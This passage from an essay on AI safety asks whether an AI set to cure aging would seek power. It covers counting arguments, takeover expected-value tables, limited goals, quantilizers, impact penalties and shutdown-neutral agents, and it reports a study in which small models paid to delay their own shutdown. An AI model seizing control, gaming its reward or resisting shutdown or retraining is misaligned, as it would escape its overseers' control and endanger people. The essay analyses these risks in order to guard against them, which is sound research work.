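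That figure includes proposals that would fail, but Bensinger's argument is about plans that succeed. Suppose half of the unusual plans would cure aging, perhaps because they involve gathering so much power. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are unusual and 250 of those work, almost none of them safely. If 1 percent of the 9,500 ordinary plans work, that adds 95 plans, of which about 86 are safe. So about 25 percent of the 345 working plans are safe.

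| Share of ordinary research plans that would cure aging | Share of all working plans that are safe |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 80 percent |
| 1 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent |

The system proposes ordinary research equally often in every row, but the rows differ in how hard aging is to cure by ordinary means. This seems to be the best version of Wentworth's point. A preference for careful research gives people most of the safety they need if such research has a reasonable chance of success, but if it has almost none, requiring a plan that works rules out nearly all the careful ones. The calculation doesn't show which row matches reality, and Ngo raised much the same question when he put cancer somewhere between chess and the galaxy.

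Looking for the plan most likely to work can be more dangerous than accepting any plan that would work. A commenter on the dialogue imagines a player asking an oracle how to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about an affair there, and loses on purpose. Good chess might have been enough to win, but blackmail would work even if the player misremembered a move.

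### Whether anything draws plans at random

Critics of counting arguments object that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the draw is made. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

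Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives an answer of 1/3. Picking a random radius and drawing the chord at a right angle through a random point on it gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle gives 1/4. All three methods sound fair. The post argues that "a random goal" or "a random mind" is ambiguous in the same way, so nobody can infer a probability of doom from the size of the space.

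One commenter replies that the choice of method hardly matters, because friendly minds would be a tiny part of almost any space of minds. The post's author answers that this is itself a counting argument. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs very often because they are useful to animals. Both end up accepting that counting is some evidence, though the author thinks it should count for less the further it is from how developers train AI.

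In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges makes a harsher version of the biological comparison, likening the case for inevitable doom to the creationist claim that working proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Evolution could make new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent similar, so getting one from the other is fairly easy. AI developers also start from what they have, mainly earlier systems and human-produced data. Gyges therefore thinks we should ask which systems developers can get to from those starting points, and whether they can learn enough to choose a good path.

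In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope dispute the argument that advanced AIs will probably be schemers, which pretend to share people's aims while pursuing their own, because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. They point out that, by similar reasoning, neural networks should memorize their training data and fail on anything new, because there are far more ways to do that than to learn the real pattern. In practice, networks usually learn the pattern. A possible reply is that engineers spent years finding methods that avoid memorization and haven't yet done the same for scheming. Even so, the example shows that a count can be badly wrong when it ignores the search method. Alex Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking also involved counting, wrote a memo criticizing the use of such arguments to predict that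 AI will be deceptive.

These objections seem right about anyone who infers danger only from the number of possible minds. They are weaker against Bensinger and Wentworth, who also give a reason why plans that work would tend to be dangerous. A nonrandom search can also be harmful. Natural selection favors whatever reproduces, including many parasites. Similarly, a search that rewards fast cures could find dangerous plans more often than a random draw would.

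Bensinger needs a premise connecting random plans to real AI. He expects the systems that machine learning is heading toward to resemble random plans, in the important respects, more closely than they resemble plans made by a civilization of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He means that everyday plans seem safe because they are weak or because they come from human brains, and that neither will be true of a powerful AI's plans.

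In the comments, Pope calls the comparison with random plans "wildly wrong". Training changes a network in small steps, and he cites evidence that the shape of the space of possible networks influences where those steps lead. He sees no reason to think this favors the same plans as drawing at random from a formal language. His opponents answer that differing from people is enough to make an AI's plans unlike human plans. Pope replies that people also differ from each other without all being dangerously misaligned, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat humanlike habits of learning. Another commenter goes further and calls language models distillations of human thought, but adds that this doesn't make them safe, since humans aren't reliably on humanity's side either.

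That last concession is important, but it isn't enough to support Bensinger's argument. A system with ordinary human failings might lie about a trial or take credit for someone else's drug. It would rarely think of giving everyone a tumor, and if it did, it would probably expect to be horrified by the result.

### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei also thinks that AI's human origins matter, and he draws on his experience of building it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a version of the power-seeking argument based on how models generalize from training. A model learns to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs, and learns in the process that gaining power helps with all of these tasks. It then seeks power on every new task, including real-world ones, either from an acquired inclination or because it reasons that power would help.

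Amodei objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as if it were proof. He has worked with AI systems for over a decade and says that neat stories about how they will generalize often turn out to be wrong. He thinks this one rests on an unstated assumption that an AI pursues a single narrow goal and cares only about results. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier than that. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personas from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

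In terms of the earlier calculation, Amodei is describing a system that usually proposes ordinary research because it has learned how decent researchers behave. He still worries that some of the strange behavior training produces will be persistent and destructive. For example, an AI might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game it wins by eliminating the other players. He rejects the idea that first principles show catastrophe to be inevitable, or even probable, but he considers it a real risk. In another essay later in 2026, he wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the biological ones.

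Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei misrepresented the people he criticized. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that stories about an AI with one goal are just easier to explain, and that an AI pursuing paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would have exactly the same results. Mowshowitz adds that power also helps with complicated goals. He sees AI's psychological complexity as a way of coping with limitations, so he expects it to fall away as AI improves.

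A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reply thinks Amodei described his opponents fairly. If an AI wants a hundred simple things, and its interest in some levels off sooner than in others, it will end up using almost everything it has on whichever levels off last. For example, suppose it has a million units of material, and it values x units of paperclips at 1,000 × ln(x) and y units of staples at y. After the first 1,000 units of paperclips, each further unit is worth more as staples, so the AI turns 99.9 percent of the material into staples and behaves almost as if it had one goal. The commenter does object that Amodei calls this a hidden assumption when his opponents have argued for it at length.

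The example shows why the number of goals matters little compared with which goals they are. If the AI valued resources for people as much as paperclips, people would get 1,000 units, which might or might not be enough to live on. Human motivations also include objections to certain methods, and these don't work like an amount of paperclips. A researcher who refuses to experiment on people without their consent doesn't start once she has enough of everything else. Yudkowsky's reply therefore doesn't answer Amodei's claim that models acquire motivations of this kind. Mowshowitz's prediction that they will fall away would answer it, if correct, but he supports that prediction only briefly, by comparison with people who become very good at something.

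### Imitation and consequentialist planning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a more detailed reason to expect those motivations to disappear. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he points out that an AI choosing actions at random would never found a company or invent a new field of science. Something has to explain how an AI that does these things finds the few actions that work, and he thinks there are only two explanations in practice.

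One way to make an AI capable is imitation, in which developers train it to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that. Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities this way, from their initial training on human text, and that they aren't ruthless by default because most of the people they imitate aren't.

The other is consequentialist planning, which means searching for actions predicted to bring about a desired outcome. Reinforcement learning can produce systems that plan this way, and Byrnes says that anyone who built them before language models became dominant will remember how ruthless they were. The search turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In medicine, it might turn "it's bad if patients report side effects" into a reason to choose patients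 who don't complain. Byrnes doesn't object to this kind of search in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

He expects imitation to reach a limit. Humanity developed language, science and industry without anyone to copy, and there would be an enormous market for AI that could do the same. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and he thinks today's models would not develop new sciences there. A model that read the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he allows that a program might keep collecting data and retraining the model, but says the learning would then come from that program rather than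 from imitation.

Such a program would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that errors would pile up unless it judged ideas by their results, and that the influence of human text would fade as it continued to do so. If the original training counts as one unit and each simulated century adds another, the original training is 10 percent of the total after nine centuries and 1 percent after 99.

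A commenter who works on the same problem suggests that developers could keep training the model's character throughout. If character training made up 5 percent of all new training, it would never fall below 5 percent of the total. The model could also judge new ideas by its existing values, as people do. The commenter thinks this is more likely than not to keep AIs nice, but is less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes accepts that people plan for consequences and mostly aren't ruthless, but he credits their lack of ruthlessness to evolved social instincts that nobody knows how to build into a machine. His critics think a model might already have a rough copy of those instincts from imitating people. It's unclear whether that copy would last through centuries of further learning, and a 5 percent share of the training doesn't guarantee any particular share of the influence on the model.

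### The mathematics of late 2026

Byrnes published his essay in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that by late November, people using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems in less than three months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most striking of these results. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were pretty sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas.

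OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that this proof used many things people had already toyed with but hadn't put together. The November proof looked "completely different" to him at first glance. So language models can go well beyond anything in their training text. This counts against Byrnes if that ability came mostly from imitation. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning, he could still be right about the limits of imitation, but his view that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation would be out of date.

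It isn't clear how much each contributed. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since a program like Lean can check millions of attempted proofs without a person reading any of them. Byrnes relies partly on studies from 2025 that played down the role of reinforcement learning. One of his commenters objected in February that such findings might not stay true for long because reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of training, and that objection looks stronger now.

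If reinforcement learning is becoming dominant, Byrnes would expect models to become more ruthless. The training experiments give him some support, since Højmark and colleagues found that graders' preferences increasingly influenced o3 as training went on. But Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model more honest and less inclined to cheat. What developers reward evidently matters, at least for models that people can still supervise. Byrnes could reply that his argument is about much stronger systems.

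He could also reply that nobody has passed his sealed-box test. Alpöge guided Claude much of the way, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) presents the result as "centaur science", in which people and machines together discover what neither could alone. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been circulating a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which others are still checking. If that proof holds up, human methods were enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the result with Claude is weaker evidence that AI can go far beyond those methods.

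People also disagree about what the proof implies for other fields. Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15 percent enriched uranium. *Understanding AI* takes that possibility seriously but suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding.

For a cure, much depends on whether the biology is more like the October proof or the November one. If researchers have already published most of the necessary ideas, a system that imitates good scientists might be able to combine them, and would probably propose the sort of research they do. If a cure needs ideas that nobody has had, developers will have to reward the system for results. Without an equivalent of Lean for medicine, they would reward changes in biomarkers or the approval of human judges, and a consequentialist search would look for the easiest way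 to produce those.

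## How limiting a goal changes what an AI has reason to do

Developers who reward a system for results can still choose how large a result to reward. They might try to give it the goal of ending aging permanently for everyone, or the limited goal of producing a therapy that succeeds in one trial with 70-year-olds within five years. Training may not install either goal exactly, but we can assume for now that it does. Both goals require much the same biology, but power is far more useful for the first.

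Much of the difference comes from scope. A trial with 2,000 volunteers needs 2,000 courses of treatment, so a factory that could make 8 billion would add nothing. Ending aging for everyone requires that factory, and probably some way of dealing with governments that ban the treatment. If the goal is to end aging for ever, the AI would never be finished, because the treatment would also have to outlast wars and reach people born thousands of years from now.

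A goal with a deadline gives an AI no reason to take actions that would help only after the deadline. If seizing control of the world's laboratories would take ten years, it would not help the AI get a trial result due in five.

A goal can also be limited by the level of certainty it requires, though this is easier to overlook. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, describes a range of systems that all keep the same room at 68 degrees. A thermostat is at one end. Near the other end is a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature, which might mean upgrading the house, buying research or building "a vast mining empire". If being 95 percent sure of the temperature were enough, nearly all of that effort would be pointless.

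Developers can also make a budget part of the goal. If the system must develop the therapy using only two laboratories and $500 million, seizing a third laboratory would count as failure. But a budget limits only the resources it lists, so the system might still persuade thousands of graduate students to work without pay.

Abundance is the clearest example of an open-ended goal. A cure for aging has a natural measure of success, since a treated person either has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old or doesn't. But more energy and more goods can always count as more abundance, until the AI has used all the matter it can reach. Grace's example of how such goals conflict is a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, because everything could be a red cube, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack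 of energy. People who want abundance could likewise become rivals of an AI that wants something very similar, such as producing as many goods as possible, whether or not anyone can use them.

Developers could turn abundance into a limited goal by setting an amount, such as enough generating capacity to give 8 billion people 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day for 20 years. That comes to 400 terawatt-hours a day, several times what the world now generates, so control over land and mines would still be very useful to an AI pursuing this goal. A limited goal can be enormous, and the limit mainly ensures that more control stops helping at some point.

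### When a takeover is worth the risk

Suppose an AI can pursue its goal through ordinary research, which succeeds with probability 0.95, or by first seizing control from people, which succeeds with probability 0.30. If the takeover fails, people shut the AI down and it achieves nothing. Achieving the limited goal is worth 1 by either route. Achieving the open-ended goal is worth 1 if people remain in control and 1,000 if the AI can continue with the whole world's resources.

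| Goal | Chance that a takeover works | Value of research | Value of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Open-ended | 0.30 | 0.95 | 300 |
| Limited | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Open-ended | 0.999 | 0.95 | 999 |

If a takeover had a 30 percent chance of success, an AI that cared only about the limited goal would do the research, while one that cared only about the open-ended goal would attempt the takeover. The AI with the open-ended goal would prefer a takeover to research at any chance of success above 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,050. If it could wait, it would do better to behave well until its chances improved. The AI with the five-year goal has much less reason to wait, since control gained in year six would be worthless to it.

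The problem is in the third row, where a takeover is almost certain to work and is therefore the more reliable way to get even a single successful trial. A limited goal protects people only while seizing control is less reliable than ordinary work, so it protects better against the first systems able to find a cure than against much stronger ones. Ngo's hope that those first systems will be bad at taking over is similarly limited.

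One way to improve matters in the third row is to make ordinary work more reliable. If developers would fund up to three independent attempts at the research, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.05³, or about 0.9999, which is higher than the takeover's. But if biology is so difficult that ordinary research has only a 1 percent chance, even a takeover with a 30 percent chance looks attractive to an AI with the limited goal. It is therefore safer to request a therapy that people could probably have developed themselves, given more time.

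The other is for the AI to care about something besides the therapy. In the third row, the takeover is better by only 0.049, so the AI would choose research if it disliked seizing control even one-twentieth as much as it liked success. In the fourth row, the dislike would have to exceed 998, about 20,000 times as much. So weak scruples can be enough to keep an AI with a limited goal from seizing control, and training seems much more likely to produce weak scruples than overwhelming ones.

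### Task-directed AI and good-enough results

Yudkowsky has argued for years that limited goals deserve serious work, though he has doubts about getting anyone to install them. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes the aim as an AGI that can "paint all cars pink" without turning everything it could ever reach into pink cars. Bostrom calls this kind of AI, which carries out short-term goals its users give it, a "genie". The alternative is a "sovereign", which makes its own long-term plans and acts on them indefinitely.

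An AI could develop a cure for aging through a long series of limited tasks. Users might ask it for 50 promising changes to reverse in old cells, then for molecules that reverse one of them, and then for a trial design. Between tasks, they could check the work, answer questions or stop. But whoever gives the orders keeps a great deal of power for as long as the system runs, and may be tempted to order something other than medicine.

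Even a simple task is surprisingly hard to write so that it has an end. Arbital illustrates this with the Disney story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey improves the order by giving the broomstick a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. This goal covers one cauldron, has a deadline and allows no score higher than 1.

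The broomstick still floods the workshop if it maximizes its expected score. After a few buckets the cauldron looks full, and the broomstick is perhaps 99.9 percent sure that it is, but its camera or memory might be wrong. Each further bucket raises the probability slightly. A sensible reasoner never reaches exactly 100 percent, so there is always a better plan that takes more effort. Similarly, an AI that maximized the chance that its trial had really met the target could keep retesting blood samples for as long as it had laboratories, and it would have a use for more laboratories.

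The remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then add a few buckets and stop, because plans that score higher don't count as better. Arbital describes this as a really limited goal, but lists several problems it leaves unsolved. Flooding the workshop is also an acceptable plan, and so is filling the cauldron and then destroying the world after 1 p.m. Some part of the broomstick's machinery might also have an open-ended goal, such as using memory as efficiently as possible.

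In the takeover example, the same rule accepts both research, which succeeds with probability 0.95, and a takeover, which succeeds with probability 0.999. The rule favors neither, so the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the system finds first. If developers raised the standard to 0.99, only the takeover would pass. Insisting on very high reliability, which is normally prudent in medicine, could therefore remove the safe option.

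### Deadlines and short horizons

Grace argues that danger requires long-term goals. For example, a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. She adds that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may not be much demand for AI with very distant goals. She says it isn't clear that training for short-term goals produces long-term ones, though she doesn't claim that it reliably produces short-term ones.

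Some theorems about shutdown also assume a patient agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that Krakovna and Kramar's result holds only if the agent discounts future rewards very little. Suppose that seizing control would take ten years and then produce a result worth ten times as much as one available today. If the result available today is worth 1, an AI that values everything 10 percent less for each year of delay values the later result at 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so it would rather seize control. An AI that halves the value for each year of delay values it at 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01, so it takes the result available today.

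Unfortunately, a real cure also takes years to test. If a trial lasts seven years, an AI that halves the value of an outcome for each year of delay gives the trial's result less than 1 percent of the weight it would give the same result today. It might well prefer a drug that improves a biomarker this month. Developers could give the AI only short tasks and handle the long-term plan themselves, but they would then have to judge each month's work without knowing how the trial would turn out.

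A fixed deadline avoids this, since success in year five counts as much as success in year one. But a deadline that is too short makes fast methods more attractive. If trials usually take about seven years, ordinary research might have only a 20 percent chance of meeting a five-year deadline, and a takeover with a 30 percent chance would then be the better plan. Russell's AI that gives everyone tumors was also trying to save time. Developers would want a deadline long enough for trials but too short for a takeover, and no such deadline exists if the AI could seize control in a month.

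An AI whose goal covers only the first five years has no reason to cause harm after that, but also no reason to prevent it. It might choose a drug that causes heart failure after 15 years, or leave automated factories running with nobody able to stop them. David Dalrymple has suggested giving AIs goals that expire, so that they prefer to shut down after a certain time. This would deal with the AI itself more easily than with the effects of what it had already done.

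### Penalties for changing the world too much

Another approach is to penalize plans that would cause large changes. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* describes Stuart Armstrong's "reduced impact" proposal as a way to keep an AI from making the world look too different from how it looks now. The post questions why anyone would build a godlike intelligence and then go to such trouble to restrain it, instead of building a weaker one. Arbital's *Limited AGI* treats low impact as partly a way of aligning an AI and partly a way of limiting it. If the penalty worked, the AI could still come up with large-scale plans, but it would have reason not to carry them out.

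An impact penalty subtracts λ times a plan's impact from the plan's value, where λ is the size of the penalty. In the takeover example, suppose the research plan has an impact of 2 and the takeover an impact of 500, which are made-up figures. For the limited goal with a near-certain takeover, research is then worth 0.95 − 2λ and the takeover 0.999 − 500λ. Research is better than the takeover if λ is above about 0.0001, and better than doing nothing if λ is below 0.475. With these figures, developers could be wrong about the right penalty by a factor of a thousand and still be safe.

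With the open-ended goal, no value of λ makes research the best option. The takeover is now worth 999 − 500λ, so research beats it only if λ is above about 2. But a penalty that high makes research worth less than zero, so the AI does nothing. At least with these numbers, an impact penalty can strengthen a limited goal but can't replace one.

In practice, the main difficulty is measuring impact. Curing aging would change pensions, families and population size, so a penalty on all change would discourage the outcome people want. Developers could exempt the therapy's effects, but they would then have to separate these from the effects of how the AI developed the therapy. Penalizing changes in the AI's own power is probably easier, and *attainable utility preservation* does roughly this. The method gives an agent several extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalizes any action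 that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a case in which the simplest version of its penalty fails. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch in the first or second step, and its only extra goal is to stay on. If each later step counts 99 percent as much as the one before, disabling the switch immediately gives the agent a value of 100 for that goal. Doing nothing for one step gives it 99, because it could still disable the switch in the next. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. If the agent had compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would have been 100. The suggested fix is to simulate several steps ahead, so that the agent compares a future in which it stays on with one in which it shuts down. This works when the model predicts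 events well. In medicine, where some effects take decades to appear, developers would have to simulate much further ahead.

### Sampling from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" restrict how hard the AI searches, rather than what it searches for, as the designs so far do. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a list of plans and how likely each would ordinarily be to come up, such as the plans that competent researchers might propose. It ranks the plans by how well they should achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original likelihood. If q is 1, it imitates the researchers, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer to choosing the best plan on the list.

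Suppose one in a million ordinary plans is catastrophic, and q is 0.01. Out of a million plans, the quantilizer keeps the best 10,000 and picks one at random. In the worst case, the catastrophic plan is among them, and its chance of being picked rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. In general, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the corresponding result for costs. The expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

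This guarantee holds even if nobody can say which plans are catastrophic, so it doesn't rely on the kind of incomplete list of requirements that made the secret drug trials look attractive. It also gives some protection against an AI handing its work to a more dangerous one, because a quantilizer that rates such delegation as highly unusual will avoid it even if the other AI would score better. That protection weakens as ordinary researchers hand more of their work to powerful AIs.

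However, the same limit applies to brilliant plans. If one in a million ordinary plans would cure aging, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. To make the cure likely, developers would need a q of about one in a million, but the guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic plan would then be 1, which gives no protection. If the cure is among the best 1 percent of what good researchers would propose, the quantilizer could find it. A group that asked researchers for 100 proposals and picked the best would have a similar chance, although the AI could presumably do this much faster.

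Quantilizers are most useful for finding a cure when good ordinary research has a reasonable chance of succeeding, which is also when most working plans are safe anyway. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly with repeated decisions. If each of 10,000 separate decisions carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. The problem can be worse when several choices combine into one plan. Three choices in a row at q = 0.01 could make a particular harmful sequence up to a million times as likely as it was among ordinary researchers. MIRI also acknowledges that a lot depends on how developers specify the base distribution. A model that predicted researchers perfectly might output only the one plan they would actually choose, leaving nothing to select from.

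### Agents indifferent to how long they run

A more recent proposal tries to remove only the motive to avoid shutdown, without limiting the goal's size. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. Given two one-year lives, the agent prefers the one in which it does more of what it wants. But it has no preference between any one-year life and any two-year life, however good or bad they are. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only that the agent reliably chooses one option over the other. When it has no preference, it chooses at random.

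Thornley argues that an agent with no preference among run lengths would not end up resisting shutdown half the time, because in real life resisting or allowing shutdown only changes the probabilities of different run lengths. He compares this to a shop that gives away ice cream and picks the flavor by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, the agent won't give up anything to make some run lengths more likely.

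Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants only paperclips because its training went wrong. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 percent chance of a short run with 1 paperclip and a 10 percent chance of a long run with 3. If it resists, it has a 10 percent chance of a short run with none and a 90 percent chance of a long run with 2. An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist, since that gives it 1.8 on average instead of 1.2. The neutral agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in short runs and 3 instead of 2 in long runs, so it allows shutdown.

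The proof requires that resisting shutdown uses up something the agent could have used for its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but gives some exceptions. A paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient place, so he recommends having several switches. An agent that resists and survives might also take this as a sign that it is powerful. If it expected 10 paperclips instead of 2 from a long run after resisting, resistance would be better for long runs and worse for short ones, and neutrality alone wouldn't determine whether it resists.

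A neutral agent can still invest in the future. Thornley describes a choice between adding $1 to a user's account now and adding nothing now but $3 later if the agent is still running. With a few more assumptions, the agent adds up the value of each option over the possible run lengths and ignores how likely those lengths are. The first option yields $1 in a short run and $1 in a long run, for a total of $2. The second yields nothing in a short run and $3 in a long run, for a total of $3, so the agent invests. A medical AI could therefore start a long trial. It would start one even if people were almost certain to switch it off the next day, which would be wasteful but not dangerous.

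Thorstad objects that neutrality can greatly reduce performance. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent chooses the short game half the time. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one only 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins instead of 100. Thorstad says the loss can grow without limit. That is true of the number of coins, but in a choice between two lengths, the neutral agent never loses more than half of what the ordinary agent would get. For a laboratory system the loss might be small, because staff can extend the run themselves whenever the work is going well. It would be larger for a system that had to keep itself running without help.

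He also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify the drawbacks. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. An AI that cared at all about people's wishes might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop, and an urgent request would also be evidence that continuing could end badly. This is plausible if the AI's training has mostly worked. Thornley intends neutrality as a backup for when it hasn't, and argues that such a simple condition should be easier to instill than good values.

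*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how easy it is to train models to be neutral about when they are shut down. The researchers trained models with a reward that shrinks each time a model repeats the same run length, which encourages it to vary its choices. They then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one test, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a summary scoring 3, and a 35 percent chance of a later one, with a summary scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 percent but lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it because it lowers the score at either shutdown time.

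In results updated in October 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that four fairly small language models still accepted such offers in 66 to 93 percent of answers after the new training, compared with 86 to 98 percent after ordinary training. When the gain from delaying shutdown was small, two of the four fell just below half. The models still almost always influenced shutdown when doing so improved their work and had no downside, so they hadn't simply become more random. The training moved them in the right direction, but nobody should yet rely on it to keep a powerful AI from resisting shutdown. The test questions were also about choices on paper, and a model may act differently when it has tools.

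Even complete neutrality would remove only one motive for seeking power. An AI that wanted to end aging for everyone might still take over hospitals if that would help however long it ran. One of the researchers concedes in the comments that such an AI might also create other agents for the same reason, although it wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide them. Combining neutrality with a limited goal would give the AI less reason to take over hospitals or create other agents.

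### Whether an AI has reason to protect its goal

Giving an AI a series of limited tasks means repeatedly changing its goal. Bostrom's list suggests that the AI would resist this, because it would do less to bring about a cure if it stopped wanting one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that part of the list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that a rational agent isn't required to preserve its goals.

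*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that when an AI abandons a goal, there is no moment at which it has a goal and neglects the necessary means. While an AI has the goal of curing aging, instrumental rationality requires it to take suitable means to that goal. If it abandons the goal, it will do nothing more about aging, but it will no longer want a cure, so it won't be failing to pursue any goal it has. The argument relies on a distinction between choosing good means to one's ends and choosing one's ends well, and the instrumental convergence thesis is only about the means.

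One reply is that an AI only needs to have the goal when it decides whether to keep it. An AI whose goal works like a desire has a mechanism that makes it choose actions it expects to achieve that goal. Abandoning the goal would make success less likely, so the same mechanism would stop the AI from deciding to abandon it. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan allows that an agent that believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to change its goals in a way that would lead it to do that act. But he says that arguments for goal preservation can't assume moral realism, roughly the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, because the convergence thesis doesn't assume it.

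The reply about the moment of deciding doesn't seem to need moral realism, though. Suppose an AI chooses whichever action it predicts will lead to the most cures. It expects an 80 percent chance of a cure if it keeps its goal and a 10 percent chance if it lets developers retrain it to work on crops. It will avoid the retraining, as it would any other action that it expected to make a cure so much less likely. Southan and his coauthors accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and they say they aren't predicting what any AI will do. So their argument may be right about what rationality requires but give developers little reassurance about an AI that plans this way.

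A limited goal is more reassuring because it gives the AI less reason to resist retraining. An AI that only wants a particular trial to succeed has some reason to avoid retraining before the trial ends, though a weak one if people would finish the trial without the AI. Once the trial succeeds, retraining can no longer affect anything the AI wants, assuming it doesn't need to be ever more certain of that success. An AI that wanted to end aging forever would always have a reason to resist retraining.

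*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that philosophical objections such as Southan's and Gallow's don't remove the safety concern but do change what the evidence has to show. If rationality doesn't guarantee that an AI will protect its goal, anyone who predicts that a particular AI will do so needs evidence about how that AI makes its choices.

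## Limiting the system to medicine instead of limiting its goal

Limiting a goal helps only if training gives the system that goal. Developers who don't trust their training could instead build an AI that knows too little about the world to threaten anyone, whatever its goal. In the earlier example of a near miss, the chance of catastrophe was 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent, where 0.5 was the chance that the AI could get the power it had a use for. If a narrow system had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that power, the total would fall to 0.036 percent, even if its goal were just as wrong. But it would be difficult to make a system this weak that was also good enough at biology to be useful.

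### What made AlphaFold work

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of this kind. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what it can stick to. Imaging a handful of proteins could take a doctoral student most of a decade. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. According to Transformer, biologists had needed about 50 years to do half of that by hand.

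Transformer attributes this to features of the problem that cancer and aging mostly lack.

| | Protein shapes | Aging |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of shapes in a standard format | Scattered records, some of them in old notebooks, that are hard to combine |
| Output | Always a three-dimensional shape | Could be a small molecule, living cells or something else |
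| Checking an answer | Compare the prediction with a measured shape | Wait to see whether treated people live longer |

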